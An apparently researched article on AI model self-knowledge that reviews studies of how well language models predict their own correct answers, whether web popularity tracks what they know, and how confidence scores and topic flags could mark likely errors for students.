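| Its prediction for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.62 |
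| Other models' actual results | 0.83 |

Knowing that the question was about itself hardly helped a model predict its results. Across all nine evaluations, self-predictions based on the test questions correlated 0.27 with the model's own results and 0.25 with those of other models. The average of other models' self-predictions was a better predictor of a model's results than its own self-predictions, and other models' actual results were a better predictor still. Leading models were no better at identifying what was specific to them.

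Self-knowledge could do little to improve predictions of the Capability results, because the models found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. But a model could have predicted well from a description just by judging which subjects are hard for models in general, so this doesn't explain why those predictions were so poor. The models' choices between two situations contained more information about which subjects are hard than the numbers they gave, but much less than other models' results did.

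These correlations are much lower than those in Deshpande and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that the academic subjects are all fairly well known, so fame helps less in ordering them. Accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are, so a model may score higher on easy questions about a minor subject than on hard questions about a famous one.

### Signs of private knowledge

If two models usually get the same questions right and wrong, a test of both will show little sign of private knowledge even if each has some. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this problem in *Masked by Consensus*. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

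The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its internal state before it answered. They then tried to predict that model's success from another model's internal state as it read the same question. Across all the questions, the other model's state was usually about as predictive as the first model's own.

They then tested the classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On all three sets of factual questions, a model's own internal state now predicted its success better than the other model's did. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. There was no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later stages of processing, which would fit a signal that depends on whether the model has found the fact in memory.

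Models therefore seem to have some private knowledge, but a classifier that can read it from a model's internal state doesn't show that the model itself can use it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests this with a delegate game, in which a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate. The author, Christopher Ackerman, had already given his 17 models the same questions, so he could check whether they delegated the ones they had got wrong.

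A model might base its choices on how hard a question looks rather than on what it knows. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, question length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The remaining correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results was at most 0.3 and varied between question sets.

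A second measure was how evenly a model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers in the earlier test. In the best case, this uncertainty correlated with the choice to pass at nearly 0.5. The models therefore seemed to use some internal sign of doubt, though that sign only moderately predicted whether they were wrong.

The models often gave at least as much weight to outside cues, some of which were misleading. Several were more likely to pass questions with numerical answers to their teammate, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did better than either the model or its teammate alone, gaining 5.4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones.

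The delegate game is good evidence that models do more than repeat what people find difficult. It is less conclusive about whether their choices reflect their own knowledge or what is hard for language models in general, because Ackerman's controls don't cover every reason a question can be hard for models. Comparing each model's choices with the other 16 models' errors would help to separate the two.

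Studies that go beyond factual knowledge disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's explanation of its answer with an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests some private self-knowledge, but about how a model makes decisions rather than which topics it knows.

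### Can training teach self-knowledge?

Steyvers and colleagues trained models to report their uncertainty more accurately. They asked a model each question several times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. They looked up how accurate answers with that level of consistency usually were, and trained the model to report that figure as its confidence. When the task was to compare two questions, they trained the model to choose the one it had answered more consistently.

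Training GPT-4.1-mini on confidence scores raised the scores' AUROC by 0.17 on new questions from the same tests and by 0.05 on unfamiliar tests. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model hadn't simply learned more answers. But training on one task didn't improve performance on the other.

If a model used the same internal estimate for both tasks, better access to that estimate should have helped with both. The lack of transfer makes a shared estimate less likely, though the model may also have learned habits specific to each format.

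Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They made many slightly altered copies of a model. In separate conversations, they asked each copy a trivia question and asked whether it knew the answer. A copy earned two points for a right answer it said it knew, one point for any answer it said it didn't know, and nothing for a wrong answer it said it knew. They then moved the model's weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeated the process.

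To measure self-knowledge, they compared how often the model claimed to know answers it got right and answers it got wrong:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers claimed) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers claimed)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means that the model claims to know the answers it gets wrong as often as those it gets right, and a d′ of 1 is moderate. Before training, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B claimed to know 58% of the answers it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, for a d′ of 0.20. After training, the figures were 58% and 23%, for a d′ of 0.93. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, scored 0.68. It answered 93% of the questions correctly, but claimed to know 88% of the answers it got wrong.

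The improvement carried over to one new format. When Park and colleagues gave models the option of replying "I don't know", the trained models' decisions to answer or decline more often matched what they knew. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of matching decisions rose from 60% to 78%. Adding this option changes the format more than rewording a question does, but less than moving from scores to comparisons.

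Park and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented events, raising its accuracy on them from about 1% to 52%. They then gave it the self-knowledge training, using only real trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Fame can't explain this rise because the events were invented, so the result suggests that the model had learned to check its own memory.

The other figures cast doubt on this result. After training, the model answered 51.09% of these questions correctly, and its claims about whether it knew the answer matched the results 48.97% of the time. A model that always said it didn't know would have matched 48.91% of the time. Together with a d′ of 0.65, these figures imply that the model claimed to know fewer than one answer in a thousand. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the improvement comes from a handful of replies. The experiment is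 well designed for separating knowledge from fame, but it needs to be repeated.

Training a model on its own results may also teach it which questions are hard in general. Researchers usually check for this by training a second model on the same results and seeing whether it predicts the first model's correctness equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports such a test on questions from MMLU. After training, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting which of Llama's answers were right. Qwen's greater overall ability helped more than any advantage Llama had in judging its own answers.

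*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions about behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict their own behaviour from data about themselves and, in a separate test, the other model's behaviour from data about that model. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Training can make self-assessments more accurate, but neither study found that the improvement depended on access to private knowledge.

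### Familiarity doesn't reveal training data

If models could recognise what they had read, ranking texts by familiarity might show which ones were in their training data. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tried this with six models released in 2023 and 2024. They gave each model the title of a scientific paper or Wikipedia article, along with a passage from the text, a paraphrase of that passage and an unrelated passage. The model had to rank the three by how likely they were to appear under that title.

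They treated a fully correct ranking as a sign that the model had seen the text in training. The passages came from texts published in 2020, which the models had probably seen, and from versions or papers published after the models' training data ended. The ranking barely distinguished the two groups, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.57.

When the models instead rated passages from 0 to 10, they typically gave the original and the paraphrase 8 to 10 and the unrelated passage 0 to 3, for both old and new texts. GPT-4o ranked the three passages correctly for 68% of the older papers and 74% of the newer ones. It could do this by matching each passage to the title, without having read the paper.

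The result is limited because Janicki and colleagues had to infer from publication dates what the models had seen. Recognising a passage also differs from knowing a topic. A student can know a lot about the French Revolution without recognising a page from a particular textbook. Still, the experiment supports the concern that a model given a document's text can rank it sensibly from clues in the prompt alone.

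### When a shared signal is enough

A shared signal works well when models have similar strengths and weaknesses. If a school wants to find out which of 15 history topics a general-purpose chatbot is likely to know least well, the chatbot can rank village parish registers near the bottom without private self-knowledge. Another model could probably produce a similar list, and the average of several models' rankings might be better.

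The same agreement makes self-rankings a poor way to choose between models. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions, about the rate Ashuach and colleagues found for facts. On the other 20, only one model is right, and a signal that gives both the same confidence can't show which one to trust.

If a model ranks its familiarity with topics by their fame, the ranking is most likely to mislead when the model's training was unusual. A model trained on parish registers might know them much better than other models do, yet still rank them at the bottom. Another model's developer might filter out most material on a famous subject but leave passing references to it. The model could learn from these that the subject is famous without learning enough to answer questions about it. It could then rank the subject near the top and answer questions about it incorrectly.

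Both cases would also make good tests of self-knowledge. A researcher could ask a model to rank topics by how well it knows them, before and after extra training on an obscure topic such as parish registers, and test its accuracy on them each time. If its accuracy on parish registers rose well above its accuracy on crop rotation but the ranking stayed the same, the model would be reporting fame. If parish registers moved up the ranking, the researcher could ask a copy without the extra training to make the same comparisons, to check that the change came from what the model had learned.

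## Does web popularity show what a model knows?

If a model's ranking of topics mostly follows their fame, a researcher could count web pages instead of asking the model. Page counts are a fair guide to models' knowledge of actors, athletes and news events, but a poor one for researchers and technical subjects. A high count for a famous topic also doesn't show that a model can answer narrow questions about it.

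### From web page to recall

The number of web pages about a subject may indicate how well a model knows it, because models train largely on web text. A subject with many pages should appear often in the training data, and that repetition should make facts about it easier to recall. Repetition varies widely between subjects. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, an open model. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less. Researchers therefore usually compare counts on a logarithmic scale, where going from 10 pages to 100 is as big a step as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

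Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether models answer a question better when more of their training documents cover the fact. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city Dante was born in. The open model BLOOM answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that those questions were not harder in themselves.

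To check that the documents themselves affected accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had few, because the model had already got most of those wrong.

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders need a substitute for these counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. Over 14,000 questions, the correlation between views and accuracy ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to about 0.4 for a version of GPT-3. The correlation was weak for questions such as which country a place is in, because the place's name often reveals the answer. Larger models did better than smaller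 ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, three models of very different sizes all scored between 15 and 19%. Today's models recall far more than these did, but popularity still matters, as Li and Shi's results for news events show.

### Where the count goes wrong

A search engine's hit count is an estimate that can change between searches even when the web has barely changed. It also reflects the engine's index, which may differ a lot from a model's training data. This could be one reason search counts matched expert ratings less well than self-assessments did in Deshpande and colleagues' study.

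Counting the web pages that contain a name can overestimate or underestimate how often a topic is mentioned. "Queen" is a band, but most pages containing the word are about something else. A search for "Danish Sound tolls" misses pages that call them the Sound Dues. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a tool that works out which person or thing each mention refers to. The tool found relevant passages better than a plain text search did, for both rare and famous names. Even a correct total doesn't show how often each name is used, so *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts separately how often training text mentions something and how often it uses one particular name for it.

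Repeated pages inflate hit counts too. If 500 websites copy a press release, the search engine may report 500 pages, but developers often remove duplicates before training. Many other pages contain a name but almost no information about it. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a question, and only a third contained enough information to answer it. On average, only 9% of the models in Li and Shi's panel recognised the engineers credited as authors on GPT-5's system card, a long, widely read safety document.

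A web search today counts pages published after a model's training data ends, but the model can't have learned from them. Later training data doesn't guarantee recognition, though. Li and Shi tested whether models recognised the DeepSeek-V3 report's authors. The report was published in December 2024. Models whose data ended before then recognised 1% of the authors on average, and models with later data recognised 12%. Between the same two groups of models, recognition of people and topics that had long been on the web rose by 35 percentage points, because the later models were better in general. Recognition of the GPT-5 authors did not rise.

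Filtering the training data makes web popularity an even less reliable guide to what a model knows, because a live search can't show which documents a developer removed. Kandpal and colleagues' two models were trained on text from the same web, but one model's training data lacked the documents it needed. A search engine would have given the same counts for both.

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions in five large text collections, including Wikipedia. The rank correlations between the collections' counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. When a model's training data is secret, a count from an open collection can therefore substitute fairly well for a count from the training data, unless the developer deliberately left a subject out.

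### Three kinds of popularity

A question about a fact usually involves two things, such as a film and its director, and each may be well known without the link between them being well known. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, measured all three:

- question popularity: the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the film
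- answer popularity: the same number for the director
- relation popularity: the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both

They asked Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and GPT-3.5 who directed particular films, who performed particular songs and where particular basketball players were born. They measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, so the results may not carry over to confidence scores that a model writes out.

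Accuracy and confidence both rose with all three kinds of popularity. Relation popularity usually had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.13 to 0.54 across the models and question sets. The models were overconfident overall, but less so on popular subjects, because accuracy rose faster than confidence.

In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, question popularity had a higher correlation with confidence than with accuracy. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model may become confident just because it is familiar with the question. But the comparison favors confidence, because each answer is either right or wrong, and the many ties this creates limit the correlation with accuracy to about √(3a(1 − a)), where *a* is the share of right answers. GPT-3.5 got 95% of the film questions right, so its correlation with accuracy on them could be at most about 0.39. Confidence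 has no such limit. If each correlation with accuracy is divided by its limit, the correlation with confidence is higher in only four of the nine combinations, and in one of those the difference is almost zero.

### Why a familiar question can mislead

Qwen2's answers about basketball players are better evidence of false confidence. Its confidence rose slightly with the player's fame (a correlation of 0.15), but its accuracy hardly rose (0.01). It got 10% of the birthplaces right, but its average confidence was 75%.

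A model's training data may contain a lot about a player's career but very little about where the player was born. A question about the player's birthplace still contains a familiar name, and the training data includes many cities that could serve as an answer. Ni and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be more famous than the right ones, but usually appeared with the subject of the question in fewer articles than the right ones did. The models seemed to fall back on common answers that fitted the type of question.

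The same thing could happen with a school topic. An enormous number of web pages cover the French Revolution, but few give the price of bread in Lyon in a particular week of 1789. A student who asks for that price is asking for an obscure fact about a famous topic, and neither the topic's hit count nor a high self-rating for the topic shows that the fact is obscure.

An obscure subject can also have well-known facts. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) report that language models struggle with rare combinations of subject and relation but can retain popular relations of less common subjects. Counting only the pages about a subject misses both cases. Kandpal and colleagues found that such counts did not track accuracy on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

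### Predicting which answers are right

Ni and colleagues then used popularity to predict whether each answer was correct. They couldn't use the true answer, so they measured the popularity of the model's answer and counted the articles that mentioned both that answer and the subject. They trained a small program on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

| Information used | Correct predictions, average |
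|---|---|
| The model's own statement that it can or can't answer | 53.9% |
| Question popularity | 68.7% |
| Answer probability | 78.4% |
| Articles mentioning both subject and answer | 79.9% |
| Answer probability and question popularity | 79.2% |
| Answer probability and the model's own popularity ratings | 80.3% |
| Answer probability and articles mentioning both | 83.0% |
| Answer probability and all three counts | 83.7% |

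Adding all three counts to the answer probability improved predictions by 5.24 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from the count of articles that mentioned both subject and answer. Question popularity, the only count available before the model answers, added 0.7 points.

The gain also varied widely between models. For film questions, it was 10.1 points with Llama 3 and 12.7 with Qwen2, but only 0.4 with GPT-3.5, which got nearly all of them right. GPT-3.5's average gain over the three sets was 1.6 points. Stronger models may therefore benefit less.

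The percentages may not apply to everyday use. Llama 3 got 13% of the basketball questions right, so a program that always predicted a wrong answer should be correct 87% of the time. The best combination in the study was correct 72% of the time, which makes sense only if the test questions had a more even mix of right and wrong answers.

The models produced the popularity ratings in the table by scoring their familiarity with the subject, the answer and the link between them from 1 to 10. These ratings added 1.9 points, about a third as much as the real counts. Showing the models up to ten examples with scores based on real counts didn't make their ratings more useful. This is a mild reason for caution about anchored ranking, which also relies on rated examples.

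### What models claimed to know about bacteria

Bacteria are a convenient test case because each species has a formal name that is easy to search for, and biologists have recorded many species' traits. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate their knowledge of 3,884 species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if they didn't recognise the name or had too little information.

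All 22 models chose the same label for only 91 species. They used two labels for 1,046 species, three for 2,291 and all four for 456. Every model labelled its knowledge of *Escherichia coli* as extensive and its knowledge of some recently described species as limited.

The small number of unanimous species exaggerates the disagreement. If each model independently chose the usual label 90% of the time, all 22 would agree on only about 10% of species. Models also have different thresholds for "extensive". GPT-4 used that label for 111 species and GPT-4o-mini for 1,391. Münch and colleagues also trace some disagreements to species names, including recently reclassified ones such as *Metamycoplasma arthritidis* and Latin spelling variants like "terra" and "terrae".

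The researchers compared the labels with the number of Google results for each species, which ranged from 118 million for *E. coli* to four for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*. The rank correlation was 0.704 for GPT-4 and 0.362 for GPT-4o-mini. Each figure excludes the species that the model labelled "NA", so the two cover different sets of species. GPT-4 used that label about twice as often as most other models.

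The prompt probably raised these correlations. It described "limited" species as typically having fewer than 10 scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. A model following these instructions would estimate how much scientists had published about a species, even if it knew the species much better or worse than the amount of published research suggested.

The Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Web Alignment Gap Analysis*, from the same project, treats a weak match with web popularity as a fault in the model, calling such models overconfident about obscure species or unsure about well-documented ones. But the mismatch alone doesn't show that the model is wrong, and testing it on the species' traits would be a better check.

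#### Invented species and real traits

Münch and colleagues also gave 57 models 200 invented names. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and others combined a real part of a name with a false one, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum". The models claimed some knowledge in 33.6% of their replies, even though the prompt told them to answer "NA" for names that weren't real. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for the small Llama 3.2 3B. A Google count would be a useful second check, since an exact search for a made-up species should return almost nothing.

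The most important test was whether models gave better answers about species they claimed to know more about. The models had to state traits of each real species, such as its shape, whether it can move and whether it causes disease in plants, by choosing from fixed options, and they couldn't decline to answer. Münch and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer so that the most common answer doesn't dominate the score.

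| Claimed knowledge | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Limited | 72.6% |
| Moderate | 76.2% |
| Extensive | 79.7% |

The labels are in the right order, and accuracy tended to rise with claimed knowledge for eight of the nine traits with enough data. But accuracy differs by only 7 points between the lowest and highest labels, so a student who trusted every "extensive" label would still encounter many errors.

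The label helped much more for some traits. One was Gram staining, a standard laboratory test that sorts bacteria by their cell walls. When the researchers kept only "extensive" species and the best model for each trait, balanced accuracy for Gram staining rose from 69.5% to 98.1%. Part of that gain may come from dropping the hardest cases, because models did badly on species that give variable results. Accuracy for tolerance of extreme environments fell by 7 points.

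The study doesn't report whether a model's label predicted accuracy among species with similar Google counts. So the label may have helped only because it reflected how well known the species was. If so, the count could have predicted accuracy just as well.

### News events, actors and researchers

Li and Shi's recognition test gives the clearest evidence of when page views predict what models recognise. They tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and recorded each event's English Wikipedia page views for about a year from its start. The models recognised 61% on average of the least-viewed tenth of events, which typically had about 2,400 views, and 95% of the most-viewed tenth, which had about 3.3 million. Recognition rose from each tenth to the next, and total views explained about 39% of the variation in recognition between events.

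Peak interest mattered more than how long interest lasted. Views on the busiest day explained 34% of the differences by themselves, and duration added only about 4.5 percentage points. Li and Shi attribute this to people writing most of the text about an event when attention peaks, while later readers add views but not much text.

News coverage predicted recognition less well than page views did. For the 118 events with usable data, the number of news items containing the event's name explained only 9% of the differences in recognition. Li and Shi blame the search, which looked for the exact name and missed reports that described the event in other words. The news database also returned results for only some events, so the comparison with page views isn't quite fair.

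The 39% figure probably overstates the link between page views and recognition a little. Li and Shi chose events from across the range of popularity, which makes a relationship easier to see than in a random sample. Popular events also had longer reference texts for the grader to check answers against. After allowing for this difference in length, recognition still rose about 10 points with each tenfold increase in views. However, every event had its own Wikipedia article, so the sample contains nothing as obscure as one village's parish registers.

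Outside the news, the value of page views depended on the kind of subject:

| Group | Correlation between page views and recognition |
|---|---|
| Athletes | 0.86 |
| Actors | 0.83 |
| AI models | 0.48 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.23 |
| Open-source software | 0.20 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.11 |
| Less prominent researchers | 0.05 |

Some of the figures are low because models recognised the named methods 92% of the time and the open-source projects 87% of the time, which left little variation for page views to explain. That can't explain the low figure for researchers, whom the models recognised much less often. But only 8% of the less prominent researchers had a Wikipedia article, so their figure is based on a small and unusual group. Across all of Li and Shi's subjects, 66% had no article, so page views can't rank most of them.

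Page views also measure what people are reading now, while a model learns from text that has built up over years. An old software library's Wikipedia page may have few readers even though the library appears in thousands of programming guides. Wide use doesn't guarantee that people write much about something either. The website tuixue.online, which tracked US visa appointments, had a peak audience of nearly a million, but only 39% of the models recognised it, compared with 78% for nanoGPT, a programming project with a far smaller audience. Li and Shi think people passed on what the visa site did without writing down its name.

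### What counts add to a self-assessment

For actors, athletes and news events, page views are a good first guide to what a model knows. For less prominent researchers, citation counts are a better guide, though they explain only about 22% of the differences in recognition. For bacteria, the number of exact matches for a species name gives a rough ranking of familiarity and can help identify invented names. Broad topics are harder to measure because they often have no single name to count. For example, a search for "causes of the French Revolution" finds pages that use that phrase but misses most histories of the period.

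Counting web pages about a topic will often add little to the model's own ranking, since that ranking also seems to follow fame. This fits Ni and colleagues' finding that question popularity added less than a percentage point to the model's answer probability. Counting pages that mention both the subject and the proposed answer is more useful because it concerns the particular fact.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of count to decide when a model should look something up. Before the model answers, the system checks how often the names in the question appear in OLMo-2's training text of about 4 trillion tokens, and looks them up if the average is below 1,000. As the model writes, the system checks whether the names the model links ever appear near each other in that text. If they never do, the system searches for evidence and has the model rewrite the sentence.

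With the smallest OLMo-2 model, the full system answered 32.7% of one set of multi-step questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 30.2% without the check on single names and to 27.6% without the check on pairs. OLMo-2's training text also worked as a substitute for GPT-5-chat's undisclosed training data. With GPT-5-chat, the system scored 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative.

Min and colleagues also compared their system with others that look things up when the model's word probabilities or internal state suggest uncertainty. On questions about the rarest names, which appeared at most ten times in the training text, two of these systems did almost no better than a model with no lookup. They were more competitive on names that appeared 11 to 1,000 times, perhaps because the model had partly learned those. The systems also differ in what they search for, so the use of counts may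 not fully explain the results. Still, the results suggest using counts for names a model has hardly seen and giving more weight to its signs of uncertainty for names it has partly learned.

Counting how often two names appear together in a text collection is most useful for finding claims that need checking. If a large collection never mentions a player and a city together, the claim that the player was born there needs checking, though the text may have used another name for either. Finding them together doesn't confirm the claim, because the player may only have played a match there.

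## Can self-assessment flag the answers that will be wrong?

A knowledge-gap flag warns that a model is likely to be unreliable on a topic. Flags based on a good ranking of topics by familiarity can reduce the number of unmarked errors that reach a student. Many errors will still get through unmarked, because models also make mistakes on familiar topics. Someone has to grade some of the model's answers to decide where in the ranking the flags should start.

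### Choosing a cut-off

A ranking alone can't set a cut-off for flagging answers, because it gives the order of topics but not the model's accuracy on each. Two models might both rank parish registers last, even if one gets 90% of questions about them right and the other gets 20%. A rule such as "flag the bottom 20 topics" could then produce 20 needless warnings for one model and too few for the other.

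A teacher can find a rough cut-off in the ranking by grading answers on a sample of topics. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on 20 topics that are gaps and 92% right on 80 others. The teacher picks ten topics spread evenly through the ranking, asks 20 questions on each, and counts a topic as a gap if the model gets fewer than 16 right. That test would misjudge about 5% of gaps and 2% of other topics.

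No real ranking will put all 20 gaps at the bottom, so any cut-off will miss some gaps and raise some false alarms. The next table shows how several cut-offs might work for this model. The numbers of gaps caught are invented, and the accuracy figures are calculated from them.

| Topics flagged | Gaps caught | Gaps missed | False alarms | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 | 85.6% |
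| Lowest 10 | 7 | 13 | 3 | 87.4% |
| Lowest 20 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 88.4% |
| Lowest 30 | 14 | 6 | 16 | 89.3% |
| Lowest 50 | 18 | 2 | 32 | 90.7% |

With 30 topics flagged, the other 70 consist of 6 gaps and 64 topics the model knows well. Accuracy on those 70 is (6 × 60 + 64 × 92) / 70, or 89.3%. About one unflagged answer in nine is still wrong, compared with one answer in seven without flags. The model gets 77% right on the flagged topics, so most flagged answers are correct.

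The best cut-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a gap than to raise a false alarm. Flagging 30 topics instead of 20 catches three more gaps and adds seven false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed gap is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Going from 30 to 50 catches four more gaps and adds 16 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed gap is more than four times as bad. False alarms do little harm if a flag only triggers an automatic check, but they do more if students see so many warnings that they start to ignore them.

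### Do wrong answers cluster by topic?

Even a topic flag that marked all 20 gaps and raised no false alarms would leave 8% of the answers on unflagged topics wrong. If students ask 100 questions on each of the 70 unflagged topics in the example, they get 752 wrong answers, 240 on the six missed gaps and 512 on topics the model knows well. Catching those 512 would require flagging topics on which the model is usually right. Topic flags are therefore most useful when a model's errors are concentrated in a few topics.

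In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open models on 8,640 French quiz questions covering 288 topics and found that the models did little better than guessing on some topics. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. Average accuracy was 60% on questions labelled beginner for human players, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones.

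The models' accuracy stayed close to 25% at every difficulty level on the six topics with the lowest average accuracy, which included French cheeses, the explorer Mike Horn and the tennis player John McEnroe. Five French speakers who took the same quizzes did gradually worse as the questions got harder. If this pattern is typical, a model that fails expert questions about cheese may not know the basics either, and it would be better to flag the whole topic than only the hard questions.

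The flat result is partly due to how the topics were selected. The researchers chose the topics with the lowest accuracy, and when a topic's average is close to chance, accuracy at any difficulty level can't be far above it. Topics with an average of about 40% would be a better test, because accuracy would have room to fall as the questions got harder. The figures are also averages over 30 models of up to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how concentrated the errors of one leading model are.

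The study also gives reason to distrust rankings based on fame. McEnroe and French cheeses are well known, so a model that ranked topics by fame could easily place them above topics it knows better. All 30 models knew the diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, a town in India, but only four knew what appears on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant. Mosolova and Seddah didn't ask the models to assess themselves, so it is unclear whether the models would have flagged the right topics.

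A flag may not be reliable in another language either. Of 3,300 questions asked in six languages, an average of 52% got a right answer in some languages and a wrong one in others. Lucky guesses account for part of that, since a model that guessed separately in each language would be inconsistent on 82% of questions. It is still safer to grade the sample in the language students will use.

### Flagging single answers

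Confidence in a single answer might reveal mistakes on topics a model knows well, though its usefulness may depend on the subject. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Cacioli then sorted the questions into six groups and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

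| Questions | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional, such as law, medicine and accounting | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 20% of right answers would catch about 54% of wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.750, but only 39% at 0.655. Models use only a few distinct scores, so a cut-off that flags exactly 20% of right answers may not exist.

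The top and bottom of the table are more reliable than the middle. When Cacioli resampled the questions 500 times, the applied group always came first, and formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. Models had their lowest average accuracy on the applied questions (83%), so these weren't easier than the others. Cacioli suggests, but didn't test, that a model may have a clearer sign of whether it has retrieved a specific fact, whereas in mathematics a chain of plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer.

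The ranking of subjects is an average over 33 models and can't show where a particular model's confidence is trustworthy. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, the model's strengths in one half typically had a correlation of only 0.16 with its strengths in the other. Leading models made few mistakes, and the typical estimate for one model in one subject group was based on 20 wrong answers. A school that wanted to use confidence scores for chemistry would have to grade many chemistry answers from the model it uses.

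A cut-off may also stop working when the model changes. Google's Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had confidently got wrong, and its AUROC was 0.771, up from 0.565. But its average confidence was still 91 on the questions it got wrong that the older model had got right. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had a lower average confidence, 72, on the 31 questions it got wrong that Opus 4.1 had got right. A cut-off of 80 would probably catch many of Opus 4.7's new mistakes but few of Gemma 4's.

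The wording of the confidence question also matters. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Their results on that test did not predict how well their 0-to-100 scores worked (a correlation of 0.00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, yet its scores had an AUROC of 0.769. Anyone setting a cut-off should therefore use the same prompt for the graded sample and for students' questions.

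The program that reads the scores can also create a false result. In the first version of the study, it filled in 50 whenever it couldn't find a score, which happened in 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. This made the model's confidence look almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.530. The AUROC was 0.800 without the filled-in scores.

### How often do models guess?

A model that acted on its own doubts would need fewer flags, because it would say when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is closer to a guessing rate:

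guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rate is 4%, shared by Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

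The guessing rate leaves out every question a model got right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get fully right, which gives a guessing rate of about 57%. A model with the same accuracy and a guessing rate of 4% would give fewer than one wrong answer per 100 questions.

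A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model can tell what it knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of only 8%. To judge whether a model declines the right questions, a researcher would need to know how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

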